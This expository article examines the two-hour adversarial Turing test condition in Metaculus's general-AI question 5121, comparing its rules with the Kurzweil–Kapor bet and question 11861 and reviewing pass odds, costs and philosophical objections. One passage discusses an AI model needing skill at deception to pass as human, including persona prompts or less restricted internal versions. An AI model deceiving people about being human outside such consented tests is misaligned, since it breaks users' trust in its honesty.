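# The two-hour adversarial Turing test in Metaculus's question on general AI

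## What the question says

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events. Whoever writes a question also sets the rules for answering it in advance. Members enter forecasts, which the site combines into a community estimate. For a question about a date, each forecast is a probability distribution over possible dates. Once the event has happened, Metaculus staff resolve the question by declaring an answer under those rules, and they score the forecasters against it. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore has to predict the answer under the rules, even if the title seems to describe something different.

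In August 2020 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett opened question 5121, which asks for the date of the first general AI system. People disagree widely about what "general AI" means, so the question defines it by four conditions. One is a two-hour adversarial Turing test.

A Turing test is a trial in which a judge converses with hidden partners and tries to tell the machine from the human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to address the question of whether machines can think. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. In a three-party test, the judge talks to one human and one machine and must say which is the human, so a judge who guesses at random will pick the machine half the time. According to Physics World's *The Turing Test 2.0*, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have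 only a 70% chance of guessing right after five minutes of questioning, whereas Question 5121 requires a two-hour test.

Its four conditions apply to "a single unified software system", which must be able to do all of these things:

1. It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test.
2. It can control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
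3. It averages at least 90% on a large set of multiple-choice questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gathered from dozens of fields.
4. It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, a benchmark by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues, with only one answer allowed per problem.

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* includes a capture of Metaculus's page from 15 March 2026 that gives the two-hour condition in full. The fullest text of the resolution rules is in a copy of the question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, resolves by the same criteria as the Metaculus question.

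The system must also be "unified", which means integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on one of the multiple-choice questions or report its progress aloud while it builds the car. This requirement is meant to rule out a bundle of specialised programs under one name. A chatbot that could do nothing but pass for human could therefore win every conversation in the Turing test and still leave question 5121 open.

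### The two-hour condition, clause by clause

"A single demonstration of an AI passing such a Turing test" will be sufficient to meet the condition. However, the condition begins with a system "able to reliably pass" the test, and "reliably" suggests that one win is not enough.

How much this matters depends on what counts as one demonstration. If it is one conversation with one judge, a machine could pass by luck. A machine that fools one judge in ten would have about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and its developers would need to show only the success. If a demonstration is a whole event, in which several judges each spend two hours, a single one can be evidence of reliability, and the two phrases are compatible. The second reading is more sensible and has some support in the plural "judges", but it is not explicit in the text. The robot condition has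 a similar sentence about a single demonstration, but it causes much less trouble there because a robot would not assemble a model Ferrari by luck.

The question specifies "a 2-hour, adversarial Turing test". In a two-party test, this most naturally means one two-hour conversation. In a three-party test, the judge holds two conversations at once, and the question does not specify whether each partner gets two hours or the judge divides the two hours between them. Either way, the judge has far longer than Turing's five minutes, which leaves time to return to something a partner said early on and check whether the partner's account is still consistent.

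During the conversation, the participants "can send text, images, and audio files". The machine must therefore handle photographs and voice messages from the judge, who can also ask it to send some back, such as a picture of its kitchen or a recording of it humming a song. A bracket limits these exchanges to what "is done in ordinary text messaging applications". The condition does not require live voice or video calls, and it does not list video files, so the machine does not need a face or the ability to hold a spoken conversation in real time. A text-only test would omit the images and audio that the condition names, so it would have to qualify under the allowance for a test that is "sufficiently similar".

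The question defines "adversarial" by the instructions that the organisers give the judges, who must try to expose the machine by asking "interesting and difficult" questions that favour the humans. "Difficult" here has to mean difficult for machines, so the judges need questions that an ordinary person handles easily and a machine handles badly. A hard calculus problem favours the computer, although a partner who solved it in two seconds would reveal itself as a machine by its skill.

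The question includes instructions for the judges but does not require them to know anything about AI. People often describe it as if it did. A commenter under Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?* listed "A long, informed, adversarial Turing test" as the first of Metaculus's requirements. "Informed" means that the judges and human participants are experts on AI and its weaknesses. The term comes from a separate question that Barnett wrote two years later, Metaculus's *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). Another market, Manifold's *Will the first AI to pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test...*, repeats the wording of question 5121 almost exactly but adds that the judges are "AI experts (who understand AI weaknesses)". This makes the test much harder, because an expert would know to avoid questions that a language model can easily answer by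 inventing details, such as the questions about childhood memories that a layperson may ask.

The question requires that judges be instructed to ask questions that favour humans, but it does not explicitly require them to know about AI. Read literally, it would accept a panel of intelligent amateurs with a good briefing. One could argue that some knowledge of AI is implied, since judges without any can hardly design such questions. That is a fair argument about what makes a good test, but it is weaker as a reading of the text.

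Whether they would count in practice depends on the question's last clause. The demonstration counts only "so long as the test is well-designed to the estimation of Metaculus Admins", the site's administrators. The question gives no criteria for a well-designed test, so the administrators would have to settle many of the gaps in the wording themselves. They could reject a test because it had amateur judges, only one judge, or no images, or they could accept it anyway.

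### Three routes to resolution

Resolving the question is separate from meeting its conditions. According to Manifold's mirror, it can resolve in three ways, whichever happens first.

The first is a direct demonstration of a system that meets all four conditions. The second is a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system can meet them. The third is a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts "chosen in good faith by him".

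Only the first of these needs a Turing test. Under the second, the question resolves if a company credibly announces that its newest model meets all four conditions, even if no one has run a two-hour test. The rule does not specify what must support the announcement, though a company would find it hard to be credible about a test it had never run. A company might run the test privately and publish only the outcome, or it might cite strong results in shorter tests and argue that a two-hour test would go the same way. The text does not specify who decides whether that is good enough, though presumably it would again be Metaculus's staff.

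The committee has even more freedom. It has three members, and two votes decide. Barnett holds one vote and chooses the two experts who hold the others, so he has to persuade only one of them. The words "in good faith" are the only check on his choice. The rule doesn't specify what evidence the committee should consider. Its members could reasonably conclude that a system which builds the car, writes the code and talks as fluently as the best models of its day would also pass the Turing test, and vote accordingly.

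The question resolves to the first day on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report describes the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement that it qualifies comes later. For example, if a company presents a model in March and the model passes a proper two-hour test in October, the question could well resolve to a date in March.

### Edits since 2020

The text of Question 5121 has changed since the question opened in August 2020. Three of its four conditions refer to things from after that month. Hendrycks and colleagues published their multiple-choice questions in September 2020, APPS came out in 2021, and the model car is a "circa-2021" kit. Somebody must have rewritten the conditions in 2021 or later. The copy in Longterm Wiki links the car to a web page archived on 9 January 2025, so the text was edited again years later.

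The copies also differ on the knowledge condition. Manifold's mirror, which has the older version, requires at least 75% in every subject as well as 90% on average. The March 2026 capture requires only the average, which is easier to meet because a system can now make up for one weak subject by doing well in the others. The title has also changed. The heading on the Metaculus page now uses "general AI system", but the web address still contains the words "artificial general intelligence".

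The two-hour condition is worded identically in both copies, which is good evidence that the later edits didn't change it. But both copies postdate the rewrite that added the car and the programming problems, so they don't show how the condition read in August 2020. That rewrite may also have added the sentence about a single demonstration, which ends both the Turing condition and the robot condition in nearly the same words, as a clarification would. This is a guess, but it would explain why "reliably" appears in the same paragraph as a sentence that partly contradicts it.

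### The weaker question and the forecasts

Question 5121 is easy to confuse with question 3479, which is older and easier to satisfy. A Metaculus user named Anthony (2020) opened question 3479 on 18 January 2020, seven months before Barnett's. It asks for the first "weakly general" AI system. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its text. Question 3479 also sets four conditions and requires a unified system. A typical college-educated person should find all four of its tasks easy, whereas question 5121 requires only that "at least some humans" can complete its tasks. Question 3479 has a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college entrance exam), and the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of the car and the programming problems. In the Atari game, the system must explore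 all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Question 3479 asks for a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The American inventor Hugh Loebner held his first contest for human-like programs in Boston in November 1991. The silver prize was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text-only conversation, so the test includes no images or audio files. Question 3479 also doesn't require the test to last two hours. As worded, it is stricter than question 5121 in one respect, because the system must "reliably pass" and no later sentence says that a single success is enough. The same panel of the author and two experts votes only when people dispute whether a system qualifies, while in question 5121 the vote is a separate way for a system to qualify.

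An online essay, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of question 3479's four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. This reasoning partly applies to question 5121. Judges can learn what the latest models get wrong and change their questions, whereas a set of programming problems stays the same as models improve. It is less clear whether this makes the two-hour test harder than the robot assembly, which has no opponent but involves handling small plastic parts.

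The community estimate for question 5121 has moved considerably earlier over the past year. A listing beside Anthony's question, from around the end of 2025, gave June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. A capture in Longterm Wiki shows an estimate of September 2032 on 15 March 2026. The newest copy of Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, from after 10 November 2026, gives 15 April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. A slightly earlier copy gave 29 April 2030. The estimate therefore moved almost two and a half years earlier in roughly eight months.

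The community's median estimate of April 2030 means that it sees a 50% chance of a single system meeting all four conditions by then. It is not an estimate of when a machine will pass the two-hour test alone. The chance that one system meets all four conditions by a given date is never higher than the chance that some system meets any one of them. If the four were equally hard and independent, each would need a probability of about 84% by April 2030 for the joint chance to reach 50%. They are surely not independent, since progress in AI tends to help with all of them, but each would still need a probability of at least 50%. A forecaster could believe that machines can already pass the two-hour test and still answer 2030, or 2040, because of the condition on assembling a model car.

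The forecast works roughly as a latest date for when an AI will be able to pass the test. It doesn't predict when a test will be held, because a developer's statement or two votes in a committee could settle the question before anyone holds one.

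## What would count as a pass

Anyone running the test in question 5121 would have to make up many of the rules. The condition leaves open questions about the judges' expertise and the division of the two hours. It also doesn't specify how many judges or human participants there should be, or whether they may use AI. The most serious gap is the lack of a pass mark, because "pass" could mean fooling one judge, fooling most of them, or convincing as many as a real person would.

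Two other sets of rules for two-hour Turing tests fill most of these gaps. *A Wager on the Turing Test*, published in April 2002, gives the rules for a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Metaculus question 11861, which Barnett opened on 19 July 2022, gives rules for a "long, informed, adversarial" test. The administrators who would assess a test for question 5121 don't have to follow either set, but an organiser could borrow from both.

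| | Question 5121 | Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Question 11861 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Number and expertise open | Three, chosen by a committee | Number open; all experts on AI |
| Human participants | Number and expertise open | Three, unknown to the judges | Number open; all experts on AI |
| Two hours | Per partner or in all: open | With each partner | At least two consecutive hours with "judges" |
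| Media | Text, images, audio files | Text | Any, if they allow natural language |
| AI help for the people | Open | Forbidden | Open |
| Pass mark | Open | Two of three judges, plus a rank rule | Half the judges rate the AI above a fifth of the humans |

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil bet Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the wager. According to the rules, Turing never specified how long the questioning should last or how sophisticated the judge and the human participants should be. A committee of three settles such details. It has one member for each bettor and a third who holds a middle position, and it also picks the three judges and the three human participants. The judges must not know the participants personally or by reputation.

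In each trial, every judge interviews the computer and the three people by text chat for two hours each. That makes eight hours of interviews per judge and 24 per trial. Under the other reading of question 5121, a judge would divide two hours among the same four partners, and each would get only half an hour.

The rules also define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, whether an external computer or a neural implant. Otherwise, a participant could let a chatbot write the replies, and the judges would be comparing one machine with another. The definition also covers the judges, so they could not run the replies through an AI detector. Read strictly, it might exclude people who use a chatbot at work, though the committee would presumably apply it only to the trial. The computer may not include a human being or living neurons.

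All four candidates may invent their life histories. A computer has to invent one if a judge asks where it grew up. Because the people may also make theirs up, a judge who catches a candidate in a false biography has not necessarily found the machine.

At the end, each judge labels every candidate human or machine, and at least two of the three judges must label the computer human. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank, the middle of its three ranks, must be at least as high as the median rank of two or more of the people. The ranking matters because judges do not have to label exactly one candidate a machine. Even if all three judges called every candidate human, the computer would fail if they all ranked it last.

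A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules, though careful, do not specify how many the computer must pass. Question 5121 leaves a similar point open by using both "reliably" and "a single demonstration".

### Question 11861

When another writer listed the four conditions of question 5121 among definitions of general AI, Barnett replied that this definition was out of date and that his new question, 11861, gave a clearer and more thorough one. He meant the whole definition, including the model car, not only the Turing test. Question 5121 stayed open under its own rules, so the stricter 2022 wording does not apply to it.

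Question 11861 is only about when an AI will first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test, with experts on AI as both judges and human participants. It has no robot, exam or programming problems. "Adversarial" means that the judges must try in good faith to unmask the machine and the human participants must try in good faith to show that they are human. Under the bet's rules, the human participants only have to respond in as human a way as they can. An expert can do more, such as answer in a way that current models are known to be bad at.

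The definition of "long" is imprecise. The AI must communicate "with judges" for at least two consecutive hours, and a panel that shared one two-hour session might satisfy that. The bet's wording is more precise on this point. Question 11861 allows images and audio but does not require them, so an AI could pass using text alone.

An AI passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. In Barnett's example, which has five human participants, the AI passes if at least half the judges choose one of those five people as their best guess for the impostor.

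Someone must hold the test, because question 11861 has no equivalent of the committee vote that could resolve question 5121 without one. The question resolves when a credible document reports that an AI has passed. Metaculus's administrators will try to exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules.

### How far luck could carry a machine

Suppose each judge in the bet independently takes the computer for a human with probability *p*. The chance that exactly two of the three do is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the chance that all three do is *p*³. The chance that at least two do is therefore 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

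A computer that fools each judge 30% of the time would fool at least two of three judges in 21.6% of trials. Over three independent trials, it would have about a 52% chance (1 − 0.784³) of succeeding at least once and about a 1% chance of succeeding every time. If one success is enough, this unreliable computer has slightly better than even odds of passing. To succeed in nine trials out of ten, it would have to fool each judge about 80% of the time.

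This assumes that the judges decide independently, but they may miss the same clues. If all three always reached the same verdict, the computer's chance in a single trial would rise from 21.6% to 30%.

The rank rule works against the computer and would lower these figures. Even if the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would satisfy the rule in only 9 out of 16 trials on average, or about 56%. That figure is above half because ties count in the computer's favour. The computer would satisfy the rule at least once in three trials about 92% of the time, but in all three only about 18% of the time. The outcome of the bet could therefore depend on how many trials the computer must pass, which the rules don't specify.

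Question 11861 is much easier to pass. The AI has to rank above only one of the five human participants. A judge who ranked all six candidates at random would put the AI last one time in six, and so above at least one person five times in six. If all three judges ranked this way and at least two had to place the AI above someone, the formula above gives it about a 93% chance of passing.

The number of human participants considerably affects how hard the test is for the AI. With only one, the AI must rank above that person, and a judge who guesses will rank it higher half the time. The question lets the organisers choose the number, so they could make the test easier for the AI by recruiting more people.

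Question 11861 is strict because of its judges. With five human participants, the AI fails only if more than half the judges rank it last. Amateurs might rarely do that, but experts who know current models' weaknesses have a better chance, especially when the five participants are also experts and are trying to help them.

### Forecasts for the two tests

Metaculus has forecasts for both, though the latest available copies date from October 2025. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked about the bet, and 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. For question 11861, 175 forecasters gave a median date of 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

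That median implies a little over a 50% chance that an AI passes Barnett's test before 2030. This may be lower than the figure for the bet because of the expert judges. Another likely reason is that the bet's rules provide for a final session in 2029, while nobody has to organise a test for question 11861. The two groups of forecasters also differ, and bettors with play money were less confident that Kurzweil would win. *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, a Manifold page copied in November 2025, lists two markets on the same bet at 52% and 55%.

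A copy of question 5121 that Longterm Wiki captured on 26 February 2026 showed an estimate of April 2033, almost four years later than the estimate for question 11861. Forecasters apparently expected the Turing test to be passed well before the full set of conditions was met, even with experts as judges. The estimate for question 5121 has since moved about three years earlier, so the older figures for the other two tests may be out of date too.

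### What the two hours add

A program could pass without deserving to through luck or through a trick. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gave the example of Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist. It looked for key words and returned stock replies, so if a user mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind about him. When it found no key word, it could return to something the user had typed earlier. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But the program rarely fooled people for long when they set out to explore its abilities, which is a good argument for a long, adversarial test.

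Block then imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could type, at every point in every possible conversation of up to an hour. The programmers might take all the replies from one person, whom Block called Aunt Bertha. The machine only looks up the next line, yet it would pass any test of up to an hour. Block concluded that passing cannot by itself prove intelligence, because the intelligence in these conversations belongs to Aunt Bertha.

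In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) accepted that such a machine is logically possible and then calculated how large it would have to be. English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word, so each extra word multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 32. Shieber put the storage capacity of the observable universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, a deliberately high figure. A machine of that size would run out of stored replies after some 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to speak. Even with 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, it would last less than five minutes.

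Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) shortened the limit by also counting the time signals need to travel through such an enormous store. His blog post about that paper, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), put the limit at a few seconds.

Two hours is far beyond any of these limits. By Shieber's figure of five bits per word, a judge who typed 2,000 words would have about 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences to choose from. But if the only aim were to exclude Block's machine, five minutes of unrestricted questioning would be enough. The reason to test for longer is to catch machines that compose their replies and make mistakes that a judge needs time to find. Shieber's calculation does not apply to those machines, and he did not claim to have shown that passing a Turing test is sufficient for intelligence.

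Shieber's argument also requires repeated conversations, because one shows only that the machine had answers to the questions in it. To infer a general ability, he treated conversations as random samples from all possible ones. If a machine can handle less than half of all conversations, the probability that it responds sensibly in at least 75% of *k* samples is below *e*^(−*k*/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 samples, but 83% for three, which is hardly any assurance. A longer conversation does not remove the need for more of them, so a single two-hour success is weak evidence that a system can "reliably" pass.

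Outsiders can't tell from a transcript alone whether a machine passed. Shieber pointed out that if the judge sticks to subjects the machine's makers have prepared for, the transcript will look just as good as one from an honest test. A machine could also forward the questions to a hidden person. Block described a similar case in chess, where a player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other will seem brilliant without understanding the game. If a developer published a flawless two-hour conversation in support of a claim under question 5121, readers would still have to trust whoever chose the judge and watched the machine.

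## Why the test is hard to run

### How many games, and at what cost

One conversation takes only an afternoon. Measuring how well a machine does takes many of them. Suppose an organiser uses the three-party format and records the win rate, which is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. A perfect imitator would have a win rate of 50%. To distinguish that from a lower true win rate *p*, the organiser needs roughly this many games:

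*n* = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (0.5 − *p*)]²

The figure 1.645 limits the risk of failing a perfect imitator to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching the weaker machine. If the judge talks to both partners during the same two hours, each game takes four person-hours. If each partner gets two hours, each game takes six person-hours, because the judge has to stay for four hours.

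| True win rate | Games needed | Person-hours, two hours in all | Person-hours, two hours per partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37 | 148 | 222 |
| 40% | 153 | 612 | 918 |

The closer the machine is to passing, the more games and person-hours the test takes. For a true win rate of 45%, the organiser would need more than 600 games and nearly 2,500 person-hours. Assuming instead that the machine is weak until the games show otherwise hardly changes the numbers, which fall from 37 games to 35 and from 153 to 151.

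The formula assumes that the games are independent. They would not be if the same ten judges played all 153, because a judge who is good at spotting the machine would be good at it in every game and would probably improve with practice. Using a new judge and a new human participant for each game would avoid this but require 306 people. The hours in the table do not include recruitment, briefing or supervision.

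At $100 an hour, 612 person-hours would cost $61,200. An AI company could easily afford that, though a university group might not. Finding a few hundred AI experts who are free for an afternoon may be harder than paying them, and the organiser would have to find them again for the next model.

Question 5121 doesn't require anything on this scale, since it accepts a single demonstration. But in a small test, a good program can fail by chance and a weak one can pass. In the last traditional finals of the Loebner contest, each program faced four judges for 25 minutes each and had to fool half of them to win the silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* points out that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. If the judges were guessing, it would fool at least two of the four only 69% of the time. A program that fooled each judge 30% of the time would win 35% of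 the time.

### Signs that have little to do with ability

A judge doesn't have to find something the machine can't do. Anything it does differently from a person is enough.

A judge can easily exploit refusals to identify the machine. If asked how to make a chemical weapon, a public model will usually decline and explain why, whereas most people would say that they don't know. A milder request, such as one for a cruel joke about the judge's haircut, might also work.

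A machine can also fail by knowing too much. Steve Worswick, who created the chatbot Mitsuku, gave the example of someone asking for the population of Norway. A person would probably answer "no idea", so giving the exact figure would seem less human. The essay on the silver medal suggests that further training, or perhaps a good prompt, could fix this fairly easily, but that a system without either would fail.

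Speed and neatness can also give a program away, because few people can produce four tidy paragraphs in ten seconds. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that programs in the Loebner contest needed to simulate typing errors to fool the judges, perhaps more than they needed intelligence. Before 2017 the contest sent each character to the judge as it was typed, so a program also had to imitate the rhythm of human typing.

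The judge can ask whether the partner is an AI. Developers generally train public models to say that they are, to refuse dangerous requests, and to give full, accurate answers. This training makes a model a better assistant but hurts its chances in a Turing test. Barnett's description of question 11861, which Manifold's *AGI When?* reproduces, lists "a high level of skill at deception" among the abilities an AI would need.

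Some traders on that market think this will delay a pass for years. One sold their shares because the test seemed to require "a frontier LLM that is deeply misaligned", meaning a leading language model that does not behave as its makers should want. Another was sure that no one would ever train an AI to lie to the extent required. That is probably too strong, because a persona prompt, which tells a model to play a particular kind of person, can change much of its behaviour without new training. A developer could also use an internal version with fewer restrictions. And pretending to be human in an experiment where everyone has agreed to be deceived is different from lying to customers. Still, a company might not want to be known for building the AI that is best at passing as human.

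The other conditions of question 5121 make this harder, because the same unified system must answer at least 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and then hide most of that knowledge from the judges. Current models can change their behaviour when instructed, but keeping up the change for two hours against someone looking for a slip is much harder than doing it for one reply.

### The objection that it tests imitation

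If signs like these decide the result, a system far more capable than people could fail. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, ran into this problem when it estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who beats 95% of the population on knowledge questions and has access to experts. At least half the judges had to rate the AI as more human than at least a third of the human participants. The group acknowledged that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable, so it told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit". On that basis, eight forecasters gave AGI an average 31% chance of arriving by 2030.

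Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) posted these forecasts in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, where a commenter called the test "an odd definition to forecast on". The commenter added that the test could also mislead in the other direction, because an AI might pass and still have little economic effect if it were held back by regulation or cost more than human workers. Misha Yagudin replied that the reading "in spirit" was meant to keep such edge cases out of the forecasts. It may have kept them out, but it also makes it harder to know what event the forecasters had in mind. Forecasters on question 5121 cannot safely read the test "in spirit", because Metaculus follows the written text of its resolution criteria whenever possible.

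Nuño Sempere, one of the group's forecasters, made the objection at more length in *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test* (2023). The title refers to the test used to tell androids from humans in the film *Blade Runner*. Sempere expected people to keep finding signs that identify AI systems, such as bland speech, favourite phrases, or a poor grasp of things people rarely discuss, like shame and intimate fears. He thought these signs would matter little to what the systems could do. His example was a portrait he had edited with the image model DALL-E 2 to put a white shirt under his jacket. The model had trouble with details such as teeth, but he liked the picture and used it on his social media profiles.

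Parts of Sempere's list are now out of date. Image models have become much better at hands and lettering, and a model that can search the web can keep up with the news. So it is less clear than his title suggests that there will *always* be such a test. But his main point holds if even one giveaway lasts for a few years after AI can do most office work, because the Turing test will understate what AI can do during those years.

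A commenter under the essay on the silver medal argued that the delay would be short, because AI able to do all software research and development could also build a system that passes the test. It seems plausible that AI could do this, but someone would still have to want such a system.

Jason Hutchens made the opposite complaint earlier. According to the University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, he programmed the winner of the 1996 contest, then wrote an article about passing the Turing test "by cheating". He thought the test inadequate because it depends only on fooling people, which can be very easy. Long sessions and hostile judges answer this complaint fairly well, but they make Sempere's problem worse by giving the judge more time to find some harmless oddity.

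### What open questioning is good for

The best argument for keeping the test is that nobody can prepare for all of it. Ng pointed out that almost every AI benchmark uses questions fixed in advance. Developers then tune their models to the published questions, at least indirectly, and any fixed set covers only a narrow part of intelligence. A judge in a Turing test can ask about anything and follow up on weak answers, which is a better way to test how general a system's abilities are. Two of the other conditions in question 5121 are fixed benchmarks.

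This is a good reply, but it depends on judges using their freedom to probe ability. Under Question 5121, organisers must tell judges to unmask the machine, and a judge who can do that with one rude request has no reason to spend two hours testing reasoning and common sense. An organiser could reduce the problem by asking judges to write down the reason for each verdict. If most of them wrote "it refused to insult me", readers would at least know that the machine had failed because it was polite.

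Ng proposes dropping the impersonation but keeping the open questioning. In his Turing-AGI Test, the subject is either an AI or a skilled professional, and has a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. The judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Ng wanted a test that matched the public's understanding of AGI, and thought it would be good if every system failed, because that would reduce hype.

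Under this test, a system would not be penalized for knowing the population of Norway, but the test would cost more to run. If the work lasted three eight-hour days, each professional would spend 24 hours on it, twelve times as long as a human participant in a two-hour game. The judge would also need a fair way to score the work, and performance on one job is weak evidence of performance on others. The test would be of little use for question 5121, because a test in which nobody has to seem human is probably not "sufficiently similar".

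### Photographs and voice messages

Images and audio make the test harder for both the organiser and the machine. A judge might ask for a photograph of the partner's kitchen. The machine could generate one or copy one from the internet, though the judge might find a copied photograph with an image search. Copying would fail if the judge then asked for something specific, such as the same kitchen with a spoon balanced on a mug. A generated image would have to match the earlier one, including the tiles and the light from the window.

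Voice messages have the same problem. The machine needs to keep the same voice and accent, with believable room sound in the background, from the first message to the last. If it claims to have gone outside, the recording should probably include outdoor noise such as traffic.

The files can also reveal which participant is the machine. A phone usually stores the time and the camera model in a photograph, and sometimes the location. A generated image may lack this data or include a label identifying it as AI-made. The organiser can solve most of this by passing every file through a program that strips the extra data and saves everything in the same format. Watermarks, which Sempere listed among the signs that might expose image models, are harder to deal with because developers can hide them in the picture itself, where they may survive conversion. A judge who found one would identify the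 machine without learning anything about its abilities. The organiser would therefore need either a generator without watermarks or a rule against detection software.

The test puts the human participants' privacy at risk. Their faces, voices and homes are good evidence that they are human, but many people would not want to show these to a stranger. If the organiser publishes the conversations so that others can check the result, any files they sent become public too. But a participant who declines to send a picture may look like a machine avoiding the request. Banning personal pictures would protect the participants but also rule out some of the questions that favour them. The organiser could instead put all the participants in a rented flat with a supply of household objects, but judges would soon notice the same furniture in different people's pictures.

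### Who would organise it

Question 5121 does not make anyone responsible for running the test. Metaculus is unlikely to run it, since its question-writing guidelines normally exclude any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. The guidelines make an exception for sufficiently important questions, presumably including this one, but watching a single two-hour conversation would take eight times that limit.

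An AI company has the money to run the test and access to unrestricted versions of its models, but it also has a stake in the result. University researchers would be more credible, but they usually have to work with the models that companies sell. The Long Now Foundation appears to be the only organisation committed to a long test. According to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, the foundation will arrange the test for that bet, and no other Turing test will count towards it. Since the bet's rules allow only text, Metaculus's administrators would have to decide whether the test was similar enough to the one in question 5121 for its result to count.

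The Loebner contest once provided a regular public test, but it had a poor reputation from early on. Shieber (1993) argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, called it a publicity stunt and offered a prize to anyone who could stop it. Its conversations were also short for most of its history. In 2008 and 2009 judges had a total of five minutes to question both a human and a program, and from 2010 they had 25.

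The contest ran in its traditional form for the last time in 2018, at Bletchley Park in England. In 2019 members of the public chatted with programs they knew were programs, with no human participants for comparison. By 2020 the prize was defunct. Nobody had won the $25,000 silver prize or the $100,000 prize for passing a test that included images and sound. The $100,000 test was the closest precedent for the use of media in question 5121.

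### What happened to the questions that relied on the prize

Metaculus nevertheless opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) in September of that year, after the contest had ended. Only five people made forecasts, and their median was July 2031. The question resolved as "Ambiguous", which means that nobody received a score. Metaculus gives no reason on the question's page, but the obvious one is that the contest no longer existed.

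The choice of "Ambiguous" is slightly odd. Under Metaculus's general policy, that label is for cases where what happened is unclear, for instance because an expected source of information has disappeared. Since April 2023, Metaculus has had a separate label, "Annulled", for cases where the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. The end of the contest seems to fit "Annulled" better. The administrators could also have taken the question literally and resolved it to a date after 2100, which would have rewarded anyone who expected the medal never to be awarded.

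A more popular question, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, drew 791 forecasters. By December 2024 it had closed to new forecasts and was awaiting resolution. The community forecast stood at 60%, which does not show that any machine had passed. In Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), 41 forecasters estimate that AGI will follow 1.3 years after the test is passed.

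Question 3479, on weakly general AI, depends less on the contest because it asks for a test "of the type" that would win the silver prize, so an equivalent test can be used. Under a general Metaculus rule, administrators also try to replace a defunct source with an equivalent one, unless the question rules this out. They evidently did not do so for the medal itself, and a medal from another contest would have answered a different question.

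None of these cases required a published ruling on whether a particular Turing test was well designed, so they are weak precedents for question 5121. The general policy is a better guide. It lets administrators clarify an open question, especially one with conflicting criteria, but they must consider whether the change would be unfair to existing forecasters. The conflict between "reliably" and "a single demonstration" seems to qualify. Adding a pass mark or requiring expert judges would be harder to justify after six years and about 1,900 forecasters. If a test were disputed, the administrators could accept it, reject it and leave the question open, or decide that the wording was too unclear to score anyone.

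For especially important questions, Metaculus can also appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to decide the answer. The resolution criteria have to name the council's members, so using one to judge a Turing test for question 5121 would require editing the criteria, which now give that job to the administrators.

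## How close AI systems have come

The best evidence on the two-hour condition comes from text-only games of five and fifteen minutes, in which ordinary people often picked the machine as the human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, May 2026) reports three such experiments, all in the three-party format.

### Five-minute games

The first two experiments had 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human participant. The judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, in messages of at most 300 characters, and then chose the one who seemed human. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical judge saw about four replies from each partner.

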